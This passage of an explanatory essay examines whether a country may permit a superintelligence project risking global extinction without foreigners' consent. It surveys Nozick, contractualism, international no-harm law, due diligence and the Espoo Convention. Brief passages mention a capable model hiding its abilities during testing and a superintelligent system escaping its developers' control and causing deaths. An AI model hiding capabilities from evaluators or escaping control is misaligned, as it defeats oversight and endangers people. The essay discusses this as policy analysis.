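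A society can ban an act that might injure someone, require payment to those who get hurt, or require payment to everyone exposed to the risk. Nozick finds risks of death the hardest case, because the dead can't collect compensation. He suggests that paying everyone exposed may then be the next best thing. He also describes a market in which people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths. If the law required a payment to the estate of anyone killed, people could sell the right to that payment while alive to a company that bought many such rights.

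Extinction would destroy this market, because the company pays for the rights only if it expects to collect on some of them, and nobody would be left to pay it. Ordinary insurance fails for a similar reason. An insurer can cover house fires because most owners' houses don't burn and their premiums pay for the losses, but a worldwide catastrophe would make every policy fall due at once.

That leaves payment in advance. If the country valued a life at $1 million, it would owe each foreigner $10,000 for a 1% risk, or nearly $79 trillion in total. This is more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. Equal access to the cures would be compensation in kind, and on average it would slightly more than cover the risk. But full compensation in Nozick's sense leaves each person no worse off, and an exchange that benefited the average foreigner could still leave a healthy young person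 worse off. Nozick also thinks that merely covering a loss can be unfair, because the party who crosses the boundary then keeps all the gains from the exchange. A fairer price is the one the two sides would have negotiated beforehand, and he says actually negotiating is the best way to find it.

A country can't skip asking for consent on the grounds that it can't negotiate with 8 billion people, because governments can easily reach one another. Nozick's exception does cover costly negotiations, but only when something other than the victim's refusal stands in the way, so a country that stays silent because it expects a refusal can't use it. Other countries also wouldn't owe the developer compensation for stopping a project this dangerous, just as, on Nozick's account, a person owes none for preventing someone from playing Russian roulette on them.

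### A fair exchange of risks

Most of us would rather live with cars than do without them, which suggests a better answer to the paralysis objection than payment for every journey. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, because everyone gains the same freedom in return. Nozick thinks this is far more practical than paying people for each risk, but less fair. He points out that children who die in accidents never benefit from being free to impose risks on others.

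Hansson's version requires more than equal freedom. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), exposure is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. You may drive past my house because I may drive past yours. If I don't drive, I still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and the system can compensate me in other ways if it leaves me worse off.

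The project plainly fails this test if the cures stay mostly at home, because the average foreigner would face a 1% chance of death in exchange for a 0.25% chance of being saved. If the cures were shared equally, the average foreigner would gain from the exchange, but that alone wouldn't make it part of an equitable system. Foreigners would need some assurance that the country would keep its promise to share once it had both the cures and a very powerful technology. They would also want to know what risks they could impose in return.

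People who accept the risk from other drivers get the right to drive in return, but giving every country the right to run its own project would be disastrous. Ten independent projects, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, would bring the chance of at least one to 9.6%. One project for each of the 193 members of the United Nations would bring it to about 86%. A fair system would therefore have to ration the projects and give countries without one something else in return. One parliament can offer terms for such a system, but it can't create it alone.

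*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends asking who bears a risk, who benefits and who decides, and looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The legislators in the example have all three roles. If the cures stay mostly in their country, most foreigners bear the risk without deciding or gaining much. If the cures were shared equally, these foreigners would benefit too, but they would still have no say in the decision.

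### Justifying the gamble to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether a policy can be justified to each person separately. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so small benefits to millions of people can't simply outweigh one person's death. They disagree about whether to judge a complaint about risk by the person's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens.

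Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is the best-known defense of ex ante contractualism, which judges a policy by people's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a critique, defines the view as following the strongest individual claim, where each claim depends on what the person can expect from the policy. This explains why a mass vaccination program can be permissible although it will kill a few people, because before the injections everyone stands to gain.

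If the country shares the cures equally, the average person everywhere gains about 0.2 percentage points of survival, so the average foreigner has no complaint. If it keeps most of them at home, the average foreigner loses about 0.75 points, while the average citizen gains more than 23. This view would still permit the project, because the strongest single claim favors it, even though there are 24 losers for every winner. To avoid this result, a contractualist could give more weight to a claim not to be endangered than to a claim to be helped, but it would need about 31 times as much. A stricter version would permit a risk only if nobody could expect to be worse off, which would rule out the project whenever most of the cures stayed at home.

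Ex post contractualists look at the outcome instead. On their view, a person who dies has lost a life, and the fact that the odds looked good does not answer that person's complaint. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends this position, which also faces the paralysis objection because it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. Air travel, for example, will almost certainly kill somebody, and no passenger's holiday matters as much as that person's life.

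This view would condemn a project that offered only cheaper goods in return for a risk of extinction. The cures make the case harder, because patients who would die without them also stand to lose their lives. A contractualist could still think that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A further complication is that some deaths from flying are practically certain, while this project has a 99% chance of killing no one. If even a very unlikely death counts in full, the view would again forbid almost everything, because, as Häggström notes, crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

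*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a third option, which discounts complaints by the objective risk rather than by what people know. The distinction may matter for superintelligence. A 1% risk estimate could mean that a sound design sometimes fails by chance, or that experts are 99% confident in a design that is either safe or fatal. In the second case, the objective risk may already be close to zero or one, and if the design is fatal, the experts' confidence would do little to answer the complaint of someone it was going to kill.

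### Has anyone agreed on foreigners' behalf?

A defender of the project can't infer that people abroad have consented to it in the way we infer that airline passengers tacitly accept the ordinary risks of flying. Passengers know that planes sometimes crash, and they could have stayed at home. People abroad can't avoid a project that endangers the whole planet. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the people at risk include some who have never heard of AI or owned a computer. Even a person who uses a chatbot every day hasn't thereby accepted a risk of extinction from some later system.

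Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. Harsanyi's choosers assume they are equally likely to be anyone. In the example, they would have a 4% chance of being a citizen and a 96% chance of being a foreigner, and would expect to gain about 0.2 points whether or not the country shared the cures. They would therefore approve both arrangements, as the government that added up lives did.

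Rawls's choosers know nothing about the probabilities, so they try to make the worst position as good as possible. This rule seems to count against risking extinction, but a patient who dies early for lack of a cure is also in a very bad position, so the rule doesn't clearly settle this case. The two thought experiments can give different answers depending on how the choosers treat risk, which was already in dispute. Hansson makes this complaint about hypothetical consent in general. Even if we knew that Brazilians would accept the project under ideal conditions, nobody has actually asked them.

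Consent through a representative looks more promising, since parliaments use it to permit dangerous activities at home. But even there, a vote isn't the same as consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts politics with medicine, where one patient can refuse some interventions against the advice of many expert doctors. A citizen who voted against a nuclear power station can't veto it. The national decision is normally fair because that citizen has an equal vote and a chance to replace their representatives.

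A lawyer can accept a settlement for a client because the client hired the lawyer and can dismiss them, but can't settle a neighbor's claim, however good the terms are. Parliaments are in much the same position with people abroad, who usually haven't authorized them to act on their behalf. The border itself has no special moral power, since a foreign population could authorize a common body, or its own government could agree to a particular project. Duties of care may well extend beyond the border, although *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations* (2026) reports no legal consensus on whether states are responsible for how their emissions affect human rights abroad.

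A parliamentary vote could still give foreigners evidence about whether the risk is worth taking. A public debate may expose weak safety claims, and the legislators would die too if they were wrong. Their approval is more reassuring when the benefits are shared equally, because the average citizen then faces the same gamble as the average foreigner. When most of the cures stay at home, legislators' approval of a 1% risk for a 24% chance of being saved is little evidence about whether anyone should accept the same risk for a 0.25% chance.

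### Does building superintelligence need humanity's consent?

Some writers on AI think its developers are already violating people's rights. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) reports that prominent researchers consider superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity "an impermissible imposition". He cites an essay by Anthony Aguirre and a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

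Both works argue mainly from danger. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants to close the "gates" to autonomous general-purpose AI that is smarter than humans and build controllable tools instead. He argues that AI systems are inherently unpredictable because they learn how to reach their goals instead of following precise instructions. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, consent hardly matters, since hardly anyone would agree to near-certain death and the objection would be just as strong whether or not the developer had democratic approval. Consent matters more if the danger is real but uncertain, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a risk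 like the 10% mentioned in the Lords debate is worth taking.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues more directly that risking the world's destruction gambles with the lives of people who never agreed to it, and that a good result doesn't change this. The last point is persuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an engineer who sends a heavy load across an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, most people think the decision was wrong. Häggström finds a precedent in the first nuclear test in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but their report ended by recommending further work. The people in charge went ahead without knowing, as we now do, that it couldn't happen.

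One reply is that life without superintelligence is dangerous too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose view Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from AI development because AI might save humanity from other threats. He calls this figure his Faust parameter and regards it as a matter of individual judgment. The hope of avoiding other threats is a good reason for Aaronson to vote yes, but it doesn't show that he may accept the risk for somebody whose own figure is 0.1%. The figure is also easy to misuse, because if developers accepted a 2% risk with each new model, and the risks were independent, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

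Developers may say instead that the risk is negligible. If they could show this, they wouldn't need the world's consent. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that those who want to build artificial general intelligence bear the burden of showing that its risks are manageable, although it doesn't conclude that the work should be prohibited. Häggström agrees about the burden and thinks developers have failed to meet it. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will face, and a sufficiently capable model may hide its abilities during testing. A parliament can't meet the burden by voting, because a vote doesn't make a system safer.

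The most serious reply is that humanity could never give the consent being demanded. Häggström takes up a dilemma from Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). If everyone can veto a project that affects many people, no such project will go ahead. Without a veto, individuals can't opt out, so it is misleading to speak of informed consent. A veto would also mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, a drawback of delay acknowledged even in the proposal for an international agreement.

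Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't suit projects on this scale. He asks instead for democratically legitimate collective consent, which would require election campaigns centered on AI risk and well-informed voters. This avoids paralysis because a losing minority couldn't stop the project, though its members would still run a risk they had rejected. But elections are national. If only the developer's country held such an election, people abroad would be exposed to the risk without a vote, like the cyclist in the taxi example, even though the passengers who voted were better informed.

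## What does international law require before a state permits a dangerous activity?

People abroad can't vote out a legislature that approves a dangerous project, but their governments may have a legal claim against the country that permits it. The no-harm rule requires every state to take proper care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. The rule grew out of disputes over fumes, mines and rivers. It limits what a state may permit and sets conditions for permitting it, though it has never given outsiders a vote.

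### From a smelter to a general rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes. The tribunal attached two conditions, which the International Court of Justice quoted in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The injury must be serious, and there must be clear and convincing evidence of it. With those conditions, the rule is little help against a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

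The Court stated the idea more broadly in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. It held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania should at least have warned the ships, a duty the Court based on "elementary considerations of humanity".

Governments later applied the rule to the environment. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration affirms each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources. It also makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment in other states or in areas that belong to no state. Most lawyers read this responsibility as a limit on the right, according to *Legitimacy of International Environmental Law. The Sovereign States Overwhelmed by Obligations* (Fitzmaurice, 2017). The declaration is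 not a treaty, but in 1996 the Court recognized the general obligation as part of international law.

Two later judgments added procedural duties. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina objected to mills on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The Court said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must carry out an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that could cause such damage. In 2015 the Court decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, one of them over a road along the San Juan River. It extended the duty of assessment from industrial projects to proposed activities in general, and said that a state may then have to notify and consult its neighbors about preventive measures.

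### What due diligence demands

The no-harm rule requires a state to take reasonable care, a standard lawyers call due diligence. A state that has done everything it reasonably could to prevent an accident has complied, even if the accident happens.

A state can't choose its own standard of care. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts that clarifies and develops international law, cites a dispute from the American Civil War. British shipyards had built raiders for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the United States later demanded compensation. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral country's duty to amend insufficient laws. So as early as 1872, a state could fail to exercise due diligence because its legislature had not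 passed an adequate law.

The Commission describes the modern standard as the care expected of a good government. The state needs suitable laws and enough officials to enforce them, and it has to keep up with scientific developments. Rich countries must do more than poor ones, and more dangerous activities require stricter rules and enforcement. In 1986, chemicals from a fire at a warehouse run by Sandoz, a private company, polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately.

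Uncertainty about a danger does not excuse a state from acting. In 2025 the International Court of Justice endorsed an earlier ruling that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". States must also look for the information they need to judge how likely and serious the harm would be, so declining to investigate does not protect them.

### The steps before a permit

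The International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) set out what a careful state should do before it permits a dangerous activity. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023), but they are not a treaty, and the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them.

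Parts of the articles bind states anyway as customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as obligatory. Lawyers disagree about which parts. Fitzmaurice wrote in 2017 that the duty to notify other states rested mainly on treaties, such as the Espoo Convention on environmental impact assessment, and was not firmly settled in general international law. In its 2025 opinion, the Court said that due diligence sometimes requires states to notify and consult one another, which strengthens the case that they must do both even without a treaty.

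Before permitting the project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, the country with 328 million people would first have to check whether the articles apply. They cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk significant harm in other states, whether or not those states share a border with the country. The Commission included both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The project fits the second description. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used a nearly identical definition in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders.

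The test of risk is objective. It depends on what a properly informed observer would have recognized, so a developer's sincere belief that its system is safe does not settle the question.

If the articles apply, the country must require official permission for new projects before they start, for major changes, and for projects that are already running. The country can choose the form of permission, such as an act of the legislature or a license from an agency. If the articles cover advanced AI, the United States already falls short of them by letting companies train it without permission.

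The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The Commission left the contents of the assessment largely to national law and noted that the project's operator normally carries it out. The state then chooses an authority to evaluate the assessment and must accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions, so it can't blame the operator if it accepts a poor assessment.

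If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the country must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the information on which the assessment is based. They have up to six months to reply, and the country may not decide whether to permit the activity until they have done so. For this project, it would have to write to every other government. The Commission expected most activities to involve only a few states, and suggested that international organizations could pass on information when many were involved. States must also inform the people at risk, including those abroad, and find out their views. A developer would probably complain that a rival could overtake it in six months, while a government with few AI experts might need longer than that to reply.

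The country might instead decide that the risk is negligible and notify nobody. Any state with reasonable grounds for concern could then ask it to reconsider, but would have to document those grounds. If the country still refused, it would have to give its reasons in writing and enter into consultations if the other state asked. During these talks, the other state could ask it to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the project for a reasonable period. So the developer's government makes the first judgment about whether foreigners have a claim, but other states can challenge it.

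In the consultations, the states should seek an equitable balance of interests. They should consider how great the risk is and whether anyone could prevent or repair the harm, including harm to the environment. They should weigh the project's value to the host country against the potential harm elsewhere. Other factors are who will pay for precautions, whether the project would still be viable with them, whether a safer activity could replace it, and what standards other states apply to their own similar projects. The Commission gave none of these factors priority.

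Two governments could therefore use the same list in good faith and reach opposite answers. If the country kept most of the cures at home, it could point to 80 million early deaths prevented there, against about 79 million expected deaths abroad. Other governments could answer that extinction is irreversible, and that controllable AI tools might find many of the same cures at much less risk.

The articles also let a state withhold data vital to its national security, as well as industrial secrets and intellectual property. It must still cooperate in good faith and reveal as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the extent of the possible harm. The exception covers only the sharing of information, so the state would still have to assess the project and consult the other states concerned. But outside experts might need the training methods or the model itself to judge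 whether a safety claim was true, and those are what a developer and its government would most want to protect. Other states could then receive a description of the danger that they could not check.

### Consultation without a veto

If the talks fail, the country may still go ahead without the other states' agreement, but it must take their interests into account when it decides. The International Law Commission chose this rule because any other would in effect give affected states a veto. It also said that a state must not consult as a mere formality, with no real intention of reaching a solution.

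The Commission drew on the *Lac Lanoux* arbitration of 1957. France wanted to generate electricity with water from a lake in the Pyrenees that drained into Spain, and promised to return as much water as it took. Spain argued that the scheme needed its consent. The tribunal rejected this argument but insisted that consultations be genuine. It also recognized that a neighbor acting in bad faith could paralyze negotiations. That danger would be much greater if nearly 200 governments each had to agree.

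But *Lac Lanoux* is weak authority for a project that might kill everyone. Spain would have received its water, and nobody suggested that the project might destroy the country. The ruling supports the view that a state doesn't need permission merely because a project affects its neighbor's interests. It doesn't follow that a state may impose any danger, however great, once it has consulted its neighbor.

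The articles also preserve the affected states' other rights. A government that has taken part in consultations can still argue that international law forbids the project altogether, and the host country's duty to prevent or minimize the harm continues after the talks end. The articles support the claims of people abroad to be informed, heard and counted, but not to vote or hold a veto.

### Why a vote of parliament is no defense

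A country that skips these steps can't defend itself by pointing out that a large majority of legislators approved the project after a free debate. A second set of articles that the Commission finished in 2001, on state responsibility, treats a legislature as an organ of the state, so its acts count as the state's acts, as those of a minister or a court do. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006) reprints these articles alongside the ones on prevention. Under the articles on responsibility, international law determines whether a state has broken an international obligation, and the state can't use its own law as an excuse.

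A country cannot free itself from its international obligations by passing a statute. An Act of Parliament that permitted superintelligence could still breach Britain's obligations to Brazil, however large the majority that passed it. The parliamentary debate might help Britain only indirectly, if it showed that legislators had studied the danger and improved the precautions.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a state may commit a wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate from emissions. It specifically mentioned licenses to explore for fossil fuels, along with fossil fuel subsidies, production and consumption. All 15 judges supported the opinion, but it is not binding, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. The wrongful act is the state's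 failure to meet its obligations, not the emissions themselves. The opinion therefore doesn't make every oil license illegal, but granting one can be part of an illegal failure to act.

The International Court of Justice concluded that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies with due diligence. Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for what those companies emitted. The Court also concluded that the duty to prevent harm applies to global environmental problems, rejecting the argument that it covers only direct damage from one country to another, such as fumes drifting over a border.

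Some of this reasoning would transfer to AI more easily than the rest. Nearly every country contributes to climate change, so the Court had to explain how several states could share responsibility for the damage. A disaster caused by a single AI project would be much easier to trace to one state. But the Court demanded a stringent standard of care partly because the scientific evidence for the danger of climate change was beyond dispute. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, so a government would have a stronger case that milder precautions were enough.

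A state that breaches international law may have to stop the breach, guarantee that it won't repeat it and make reparation to the states it has injured. Only the first two remedies could help prevent extinction, and only if a court ordered them in time. The International Court of Justice has said that a finding of responsibility does not in itself require proof that the breach caused damage, which may allow a claim before any damage occurs. But the Court can decide a case between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, so a government with a good argument might have no court to hear it.

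### Would harm from software count as physical?

All this assumes that the prevention articles cover AI. They apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission chose this phrase mainly to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy. It wanted the harm to follow from the nature of the activity, by natural laws, and not from a later policy decision. Its example was a stockpile of weapons, which falls within the articles because the weapons might explode by accident, not because an army might fire them in a war.

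Much of the harm AI might do abroad would fall outside this definition. If an American system put Indian programmers out of work or misled Brazilian voters, the damage would be economic or political. A system that helped a terrorist make a virus would be a closer case, but like the weapons fired in a war, it would do harm because a person chose to use it that way.

A superintelligent system that escaped its developers' control is harder to classify. A state that wanted to avoid the articles could argue that computation isn't physically dangerous, since a data center produces heat and information. Any deaths would be caused by something later, such as a virus the system designed or a weapon it took over. An affected state could answer that the deaths would be as physical as any others, and that no government or user would have decided on them. If a faulty program opened a dam's gates and flooded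 a town across the border, few people would deny that the flood was a physical consequence of running the dam.

The remaining difference is that a superintelligent system would, in some sense, decide what to do, but the Commission was concerned with policy decisions, which people make. A system that did harm because of a flaw in its training would be more like a stockpile that exploded by accident. Loss of control therefore fits the articles better than other types of AI disaster do, although this is arguable and the Commission wrote the articles with factories and reservoirs in mind.

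If the argument failed, the older no-harm rule might still apply. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the Court referred to violations of other states' rights and did not mention physical consequences. But most of the later law on due diligence comes from environmental disputes, so a court would have to extend it to a danger that mainly threatened people and only incidentally the environment.

### Is there already a duty to regulate AI?

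Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They reason that nobody knows the probability of extinction, that experts generally accept it is above zero, and that the loss would be irreversible. They do not claim that extinction is likely.

The precautionary principle addresses this combination of uncertainty and irreversible harm. Under the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law and extends to threats to humanity's existence. They combine this principle with the right to life, which requires a state not only to refrain from killing people but also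 to protect them from threats to their lives. On this reading, a state must act against the danger from AI before anyone has proved how large it is.

The first premise is open to challenge. Fitzmaurice considers the content of the precautionary principle indeterminate and its place in general international law unresolved, and sees no clear evidence that its benefits outweigh the burdens on states. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and as part of due diligence, but not as a separate obligation. The no-harm rule is therefore a firmer basis for a duty to regulate AI than precaution alone, though precaution helps determine how much care a state must take.

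Precaution can support permitting a technology as well as restricting it. If patients die waiting for cures because of a delay, that loss is irreversible too. The Rio Declaration's reference to cost-effective measures makes this objection harder to dismiss, because a permanent ban could cost a great deal. The objection is less persuasive against testing, inspections or a temporary pause.

The right to life may give people abroad less protection. Human rights treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people in its territory or under its jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how far the obligations reach beyond that. If the United States had a duty to protect Americans from superintelligence, a law that fulfilled this duty would probably protect Nigerians as well. But the duty would be owed to Americans, so Nigerians might have no legal claim if the United States neglected it.

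Even if Druzin and colleagues are right that states have a duty to regulate, that duty would not require a state to refuse permission or to ask other countries first. A national legislature could set up a strict licensing system by itself and argue that it had done what the law requires. It could not lawfully ignore the danger, but it would still decide which precautions were enough, subject to the rules on consultation.

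### Paying for harm that crosses borders

Law can also influence a decision by making someone liable for any harm that results. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability law is poorly suited even to modest AI harms that cross borders. One example is a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The patient may also struggle to establish which country's courts and laws apply.

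Other industries offer possible remedies. Tran considers strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and rules that channel all claims to one responsible party. States or companies could also pay into a common fund. In the nuclear industry, governments sometimes pay for damage above the limit that private insurers will cover. Tran does not propose a particular institution for AI, because rival powers face large political and economic obstacles to a binding agreement.

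Such a scheme would reduce the incentive to ignore harm abroad. If developers had to insure against foreign claims, insurers would charge them more for dangerous projects, and a legislature might hear about the danger from the developers themselves. But the incentive to take care weakens as the possible disaster grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Tran notes that a catastrophe could do more damage than any single state could repair. Compensation is useless against extinction, so protection from it depends entirely on the care a state takes beforehand.

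### Could any amount of care be enough?

Suppose the country took every known precaution and cut the chance of killing everyone from 1% to 0.1%. It could say it had minimized the risk, as the articles require when a state can't prevent harm completely. The expected number of deaths abroad would still be about 7.9 million.

International law must tolerate some remaining risk, because the International Law Commission clearly expected states to go on permitting some extremely hazardous activities. Its articles give no figure for how much risk is acceptable. Other governments could reply that the country could have prevented the harm completely by refusing permission. They could point out that the Commission put prevention first and explained that minimizing means reducing the possibility of harm to the lowest point, and argue that this point is zero for a project nobody has to undertake. But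 this argument would also forbid nuclear power stations.

The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that the standard of care required of states becomes more demanding as harm becomes more likely and more serious. Many of the precautions at a nuclear power station are for use after something has failed. The containment building holds in radioactive material, and the authorities can evacuate the neighbors and hand out iodine tablets. If a project could kill everyone, its precautions would have to work before the developers lost control.

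The Court also judges a state's care by current scientific knowledge and accepted international standards. Reactor designers can draw on decades of both, but superintelligence has no such record, so a state that permitted it now would struggle to show that its precautions were adequate. If researchers eventually find a reliable safety method, a state that used it and consulted in good faith might meet the legal standard and go ahead even if every other government objected.

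## How do consultation and consent rules work in practice?

European governments have had a duty to consult other countries since the 1990s under the Espoo Convention, adopted in 1991. Their experience can show whether such a duty is useful even if the country that consults can ignore the replies. The convention makes many of the steps in the 2001 articles on prevention binding. Its members include the European Union, most European countries and Canada, but not the United States or China, according to a list from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). Two other treaties, on hazardous waste and genetically modified organisms, go further and sometimes require the other country's consent.

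### What a neighbor gets under the Espoo Convention

A government that wants to permit a nuclear power station near its border must follow the procedure in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), the current text of a treaty administered by a United Nations commission. The main duties apply to listed activities, including nuclear power stations, that are likely to cause significant harm across a border. The state where the activity would take place must notify any state it thinks may be harmed, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. If the affected state declines to take part or doesn't reply in time, the rest of the procedure no longer applies.

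If the affected state takes part, it receives an environmental impact assessment. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 105* (2021), the assessment must describe the project, the harm it might do and the reasonable alternatives. It must also explain the assumptions behind its predictions, identify gaps in knowledge and include a summary for people who aren't specialists.

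People in foreign areas at risk can send objections to the deciding authority, and their opportunity to take part must be equivalent to that of the public in the country where the decision is made. A Dutch family living near a Belgian reactor should therefore get as good a hearing as a Belgian family, even if the Dutch government has no complaint.

The two governments then consult. They can discuss how to reduce the harm and whether to drop the project. They agree at the start how long the talks will last. The state of origin must take "due account" of the assessment, the public's comments and the talks in its final decision, and must send the affected state its reasons. If important new information about harm abroad emerges before work begins, either government can ask for talks on whether to revise the decision.

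Consultation doesn't give the affected state a veto. The state of origin could answer every objection and still build the power station as planned. But it would have to give its reasons to people who had seen the evidence, and opponents at home could use the foreign experts' findings. That can improve a project or embarrass a government into dropping it.

Enforcement is also weak. If two states disagree about whether a listed project is likely to do significant harm abroad, either can take the question to an inquiry commission, which only gives advice. An Implementation Committee examines whether members have followed the rules, and the Meeting of the Parties, made up of all member governments, decides whether to endorse the committee's findings.

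Ukraine's Rivne power station, near Belarus and Poland, shows how slow this can be. In 2010, the Ukrainian regulator let two reactors there run for another 20 years without a cross-border assessment. Ukraine argued that it was continuing an activity it had already licensed. The committee answered in 2014 that, on this reasoning, countries could keep modernizing old reactors forever without assessing them. The other governments endorsed the finding against Ukraine but avoided a general rule that every extension needs an assessment. Ukraine passed a new law and notified seven countries, but according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, it still hadn't completed the procedure in December 2020, halfway through the 20-year extension.

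### The Belgian parliament and the Doel reactors

A regulator made the decision at Rivne, but in Belgium the parliament did, which raised the question of whether elected lawmakers must follow the same rules.

In 2003, the Belgian parliament decided to close the country's nuclear reactors after 40 years of operation. Two of them, Doel 1 and Doel 2, stand near Antwerp, about 20 kilometers from the Netherlands and 100 from Germany. Both started up in 1975, so they had to stop in 2015, and Doel 1 stopped producing electricity that February. But lawmakers had begun to worry about power shortages, and in June 2015 they passed a law that gave both reactors roughly ten more years. *Environmental Protection Meets Security of Electricity Supply* (Cenevska, 2021) calls this a "veritable U-turn". The operator had to invest about €700 million in the reactors.

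Belgian reactor licenses have no end date, so the reactors had to close only because the 2003 law required it. The 2015 law postponed the closures. Nobody assessed the environmental effects before the vote on the 2015 law. A few weeks after the vote, the nuclear regulator decided no assessment was necessary because it expected no additional radiological effects.

Two environmental associations asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law. They relied on the Espoo Convention and an EU directive, both of which require environmental assessments and consultation across borders. The Constitutional Court referred nine questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts.

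In July 2019, the EU court ruled in case C-411/17 that Belgium should have assessed the extension before adopting the law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations*, press release, 2019). The directive applies to "projects", which normally involve physical changes to a site, and the law itself didn't order any building work. The details of the work, which included a new pumping station and three other new buildings, were in an agreement that the government and the operator signed five months after the law was adopted. But the judges reasoned that lawmakers must have known what kind of work the extension would need, so the law and the work were parts of one project.

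The judges also found that running the modernized reactors for another decade posed environmental risks similar in scale to those of first starting them up. This made an assessment compulsory, and Belgium had to include the Netherlands because the reactors were near the border. The judges imposed no similar duty toward Germany, which surprised the lawyers who analyzed the case for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

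The timing mattered as much as the content. ClientEarth's *Advocate General recommends CJEU to correct its environmental impact assessment case law* reports that before the ruling, Juliane Kokott, one of the court's legal advisers, said Belgium had to carry out the assessment before the law passed, while all options were still open. The court agreed, even though one of the reactors still needed an administrative permit to restart. Once a parliament has promised ten more years and an operator has planned its investment around them, a neighboring country's suggestion that the reactors should close is much less likely to succeed.

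### When may a legislature skip the assessment?

Belgium might have avoided these duties because the directive exempted projects whose details a parliament had adopted in a specific law. The rationale was that the legislative process could achieve the same aims as an assessment. This has some merit, since parliaments usually debate in public and publish their documents.

The court interpreted the exemption narrowly. The law had to be as precise as a permit and give the developer the right to proceed. The lawmakers also had to have the relevant information before they voted, including the project's design and main environmental effects, the measures to limit those effects, and the alternatives the developer had considered. The court left it to the Belgian judges to decide whether these conditions were met, and they could consult the parliamentary debates and preparatory documents. But from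 what the court had seen, the lawmakers hadn't had this information.

A parliament could therefore use the exemption only if it had already done most of what an assessment would do. A 2014 amendment to the directive narrowed the exemption further. A country may now exempt a project adopted by a specific law from the rules on public consultation, provided that the directive's aims are met, but this doesn't release it from consulting other member states. The Espoo members took a similar view of legislatures in non-binding guidance that they endorsed in 2020. They said that a law extending a reactor's life can count as a decision under the convention if it authorizes the operator to continue.

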